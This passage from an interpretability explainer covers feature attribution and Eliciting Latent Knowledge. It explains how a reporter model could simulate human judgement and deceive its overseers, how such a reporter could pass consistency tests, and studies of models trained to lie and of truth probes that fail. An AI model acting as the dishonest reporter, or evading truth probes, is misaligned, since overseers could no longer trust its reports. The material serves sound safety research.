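A gradient shows how much a small change in each activation would affect the output. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every feature on a prompt, which is much faster than ablating thousands of features separately.

Gradients worked well for Guo and colleagues but poorly for Tiwari and colleagues, who found that the features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers. The two groups used gradients differently. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the size of the gradient alone. Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the change that the intervention would make. For an ablation, this is

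$$\text{estimated effect} = -\,(\text{feature's value}) \times (\text{gradient})$$

Removing a feature with a gradient of 5 and a value of 0 has no effect, while removing one with a gradient of 1 and a value of 3 changes the output by about −3. Ranking by gradient alone would put the first feature above the second. This ranking also ignores the sign, so a set chosen this way may contain features that cancel each other.

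The multiplied version predicted the right sign for 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for regressions. The regressions scored low partly because they used only the last position in the prompt, so they predicted no change for any feature that fired only earlier, which counted as wrong.

But the estimate is reliable only when the output changes roughly in proportion to the intervention. It can miss a feature that matters only above a threshold, or one whose effect has levelled off.

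### Searching for features by intervention

Researchers can also search directly for whatever changes the output as they want. This kind of search found the direction that best swapped people's birth years in Llama 2 7B, although that direction was poor at reading the year. Hoang and colleagues used a similar method to find features for a city's country. A program learned which features to copy from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris so that the model would answer "Japan" instead of "France", while facts such as the city's language stayed the same.

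The search selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 features, depending on the type of SAE. So a successful search doesn't necessarily find a small or simple mechanism.

A search with this much freedom may also find a route that the network doesn't normally use. A direction in a large model has thousands of adjustable numbers, and with only a few hundred prompts, some combination may produce the desired answers by chance. Testing the direction on new prompts and new wording reduces this risk. Researchers can also repeat the search after shuffling the desired answers among the prompts. If the shuffled search succeeds equally well on the prompts used to fit it, the original search's success on those prompts is little evidence about the concept.

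### When the effect depends on the context

A feature can matter on every prompt and still have almost no average effect on any one word. Suppose a feature helps a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and removing the feature lowers that word's score by 2. Over 100 prompts, each with a different word to copy, the average change in the score of any one of those words is only −0.02. A researcher who measured the score of the correct word on each prompt would find a change of −2 every time.

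Hoang and colleagues found that this kind of variation is normal. They removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the scores of all the words changed. The changes rarely pointed in one consistent direction. Features for facts, such as a city's country, tended to have effects along a few directions, while the effects of features for operations such as copying were usually much more scattered.

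A feature like this can be an important cause of the model's behaviour without being useful for steering.

### A procedure for testing a feature

1. **Define the behaviour and divide the prompts.** Choose a measure that captures the behaviour itself, such as whether a whole path is valid. Select features on one set of prompts and test them on another, and exclude positions after the answer.
2. **Collect candidates in more than one way.** Use activations with good labels, and also the feature's value multiplied by its gradient. For each set of candidates, choose random features that fire about as often and as strongly.
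3. **Ablate the candidates.** Keep the SAE's reconstruction error the same in both runs. Compare the effect with that of the matched random features, and measure how much the model's predictions change on unrelated text.
4. **Patch in natural values.** Move the feature's value between prompts that differ in the property, in both directions. As a control, use pairs that differ only in wording, where the patch should have no effect.
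5. **Look for backups before calling a feature inert.** Remove related features together, and repeat the ablation with later components held at their usual values. Train a new probe to see whether the information is still there.
6. **Check individual prompts.** Count how often the effect is positive, negative or absent, and try prompts with different wording and different correct answers.
7. **Confirm that the test could have found an effect.** Ablate or patch the whole layer at the same position. If that doesn't change the behaviour either, the test can't show whether the feature matters. If it does, and the feature still has no effect after the other steps, the feature is probably only a readout for this behaviour on these prompts.

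## Can a model trained to report facts learn to read their traces instead?

A feature that is only a readout can still be valuable, because it may reveal something the model's output leaves out. But finding one usually takes labelled examples, and the people who write the labels can be wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report facts people can't check. "Latent knowledge" here means information a model uses internally but doesn't show in its output.

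The main example is a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor model takes the first part of a video and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A planner then chooses the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false picture. To predict the false picture, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

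A second model, the reporter, reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it only on situations that they understand well enough to label. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these:

- The direct translator finds the variables that represent the diamond and turns them into an answer.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

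```
diamond    →  video  →  person's conclusion  →  training label
tampering  →  video
```

The human simulator answers questions about the diamond by predicting what a person would conclude, which is an effect of the facts. As with the clerk's postcodes, the labels record what someone concluded rather than the fact.

Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel 1,000 of a million examples, the direct translator's answers differ from those 1,000 labels, while a perfect human simulator's answers match every label. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that there are no mistakes. Both reporters then fit the labels equally well, so the labels don't lead training to the direct translator.

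### Penalising reporters that depend on downstream variables

One way to break the tie is to prefer simpler or faster reporters. But if the predictor describes the world atom by atom, translating its state could take more work than simulating a person.

Another proposal uses the order in which the predictor computes things. The predicted video comes last, so a reporter that needs the video depends on the most downstream part of the computation. The direct translator should need only the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes on its way to the video. The reporter would therefore choose which variables to use and pay for them:

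$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the labels} + \lambda\,(\text{cost of the variables used} + \text{cost of the reporter's own work})$$

Without the last penalty, the reporter could read the predictor's inputs and redo all its calculations without penalty. Enforcing the first penalty would mean giving the reporter the random numbers from which the predictor builds its variables, not the variables themselves, so the reporter would have to rerun each part that it used. A simpler version would attach a question-answering head to every layer of a network and prefer the heads on earlier layers.

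Suppose the predictor simulates events minute by minute. At minute 3, a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond. At minute 9, the picture rips, which reveals the theft to anyone watching. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone after three simulated minutes. The human simulator needs all nine, because its answer depends on whether people will notice the theft.

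In the counterexample, what people will believe becomes certain before the facts do. Suppose a more skilful robber makes the camera show a safe diamond from minute 2 onward, but doesn't decide whether to take the diamond until minute 5. From minute 2, it is certain that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain incurs a penalty for two minutes, while the direct translator incurs one for five.

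This shortcut can reduce the loss in training even when every label is correct. If the robber gives up and leaves the diamond behind, "yes" is the correct answer, and the dishonest reporter reaches it with less computation, so the penalty favours that reporter.

The proposal works when people's belief is an effect of the facts and so comes after them. Tampering acts like an intervention on the video, so the diamond no longer affects what the video shows. The belief then depends on the tampering alone, and the predictor may be able to predict it before it computes the facts about the diamond.

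Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can find one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that works however the predictor reasons. Their counterexample shows that the penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

### Proposals from the 2022 prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the problem, offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups several of them with the downstream penalty:

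| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Penalise the number of variables the reporter uses | Fewer variables may be enough to determine what people will believe than what is true |
| Train another model to reconstruct the video from the same variables, and penalise the reporter if it succeeds | The variables that reveal people's belief may give away less of the video than those that reveal the truth |
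| Allow only a small, fixed set of variables for each question | The predictor may store the same kind of fact in a different place each time |
| Show the reporter a random subset of the variables | If simulating a person takes far fewer variables, almost any subset that allows honest answers also allows simulation |

Another proposal was to compress the predictor's state until it could still answer many questions but no longer reproduce the video. A compressor could meet this requirement by simulating a person and storing only that person's conclusions. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure this would be computationally feasible, so this counterexample is weaker.

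Abram Demski proposed testing the reporter with interventions. The test makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that flips one answer, then reruns everything downstream. People then judge whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. For example, if the diamond is now gone, the reporter shouldn't say that it is on the pedestal.

A dishonest reporter could pass the test by treating one part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If an intervention alters the signal, the reporter instead simulates a person who assumes the diamond is gone. Altering the signal could also be the smallest change that flips the answer, so the test would select that change. The answers would be consistent with each other, but none would come from the predictor's variables for the diamond.

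### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a related problem in real networks. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it named Bob, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

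The researchers trained linear probes to detect the correct answer on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to output, so a probe could learn to detect either.

The earliest layers gave little signal. In the middle layers, where *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also found truth probes most accurate, the probes usually gave the correct answer even for Bob. In later layers they sometimes gave Bob's wrong answer instead. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts could still read the correct answer from the final layer almost as well as on Alice's (an AUC of 0.862 compared with 0.867). The original probes probably gave Bob's answer because the late layers also contain the answer the model is about to give, in a form that is easy to read, and training on Alice's prompts, where the two answers match, doesn't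 determine which one a probe reads.

Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. For example, if the best AUC on Alice's prompts was 0.90, they took the first layer with an AUC of at least 0.88. This rule needs no labels for Bob's prompts, and it resembles the proposal to prefer heads on earlier layers.

The best probes recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, they recovered 75%. In that test, the AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's own answers and 0.87 for one trained and tested on Alice's prompts.

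This was an easier problem than the vault, where a human simulator makes no mistakes in training. Here, training would have ruled out a probe that followed Bob's rule, because it would have made mistakes on Alice's prompts.

*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) found an order more like the one in the counterexample. In all six models tested, probes could identify the misconception behind an answer at an earlier layer than they could tell whether the answer was correct. The parallel is loose, because probes may not be able to read two things in the order the network computes them, and the probes may have relied partly on the wording of the questions.

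### What do truth probes track?

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model should report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Gemma 2 9B learned through reinforcement learning to lie to the rival every time. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted only on conversations with the ally had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000. The ally-only probe also reached 1.000 at some earlier layers, which fits the results for Alice and Bob.

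The 0.006 alone doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth, because the probe may have been reading the prescribed answer. With the ally, that answer and the true bit are identical, so the fitting data can't show which of them a probe reads. Testing on additional honest conversations can't show this either. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were both 100% accurate with the ally had AUCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with the rival.

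The successful probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit, because the prompt stated it. In another test, a model told to lie had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In that test, the probe fitted on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so it wasn't simply copying a word from the prompt.

A probe may also follow the model's own assessment of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then asked them whether each answer was correct. When a model's assessment was confidently wrong, directions computed from correctness labels usually ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected. This happened in all eight tests that applied a direction computed on one subject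 to the other, even when Lu computed the direction without using the model's assessments. Lu selected these cases, so the results don't show how common they are.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) likewise suggests that truth probes detect a model's internal judgement, and finds that this signal predicts when a model will retract an answer. A probe that detects the model's judgement rather than the truth may still succeed at eliciting latent knowledge, because the aim is to find out what the model has worked out, even if that is false. It would fail if the judgement only reflected what people tend to approve of.

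Common belief is harder to separate from truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that in capable models, truth probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically transformed ones. But the paper warns that the probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures. They scored statements on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Outdated beliefs, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", scored 0.43, while claims that were accepted at the time and are still true scored 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the score of the outdated beliefs by only 0.05.

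The probe's scores therefore depended little on what the character would say, but once-popular falsehoods scored well above the average falsehood. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that such probes may partly track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, set truth against several alternatives. They had models play characters such as a flat-earther, then placed true and false answers after the same instructions to play the character. In three further tests, the false answer was the more likely one, matched a character's private belief, or was the only one that followed a formatting instruction. The table gives AUCs for four of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

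| What the probe learned from | Playing a character | Likelihood | Private belief | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

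Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three further tests, and all but one scored below chance on following instructions. The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training examples included correct answers that disobeyed an instruction, so its success on the instruction test is unsurprising. Its result with characters is stronger evidence, because its training included no such characters. But some confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three further tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 with characters.

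These repairs all rely on correct labels for cases where the truth and its rival differ. For the vault, researchers could stage thefts that fool people watching the camera, then label each one with the diamond's true location. But the reporter might then learn to simulate a judge more careful than any in the training data, and a good enough trick would still fool that judge. The Alignment Research Center raises this problem for training on ever more careful judges.

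Methods that need no labels haven't solved this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of them, along with methods that train on easy questions with the aim of generalising to hard ones. None worked reliably on data where some other feature stood out more than truth, and combining methods helped only partly. Having one language model describe another's activations in words has a similar weakness. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that the descriptions often reflected what the describing model had learned about the world rather than what the other model had learned.
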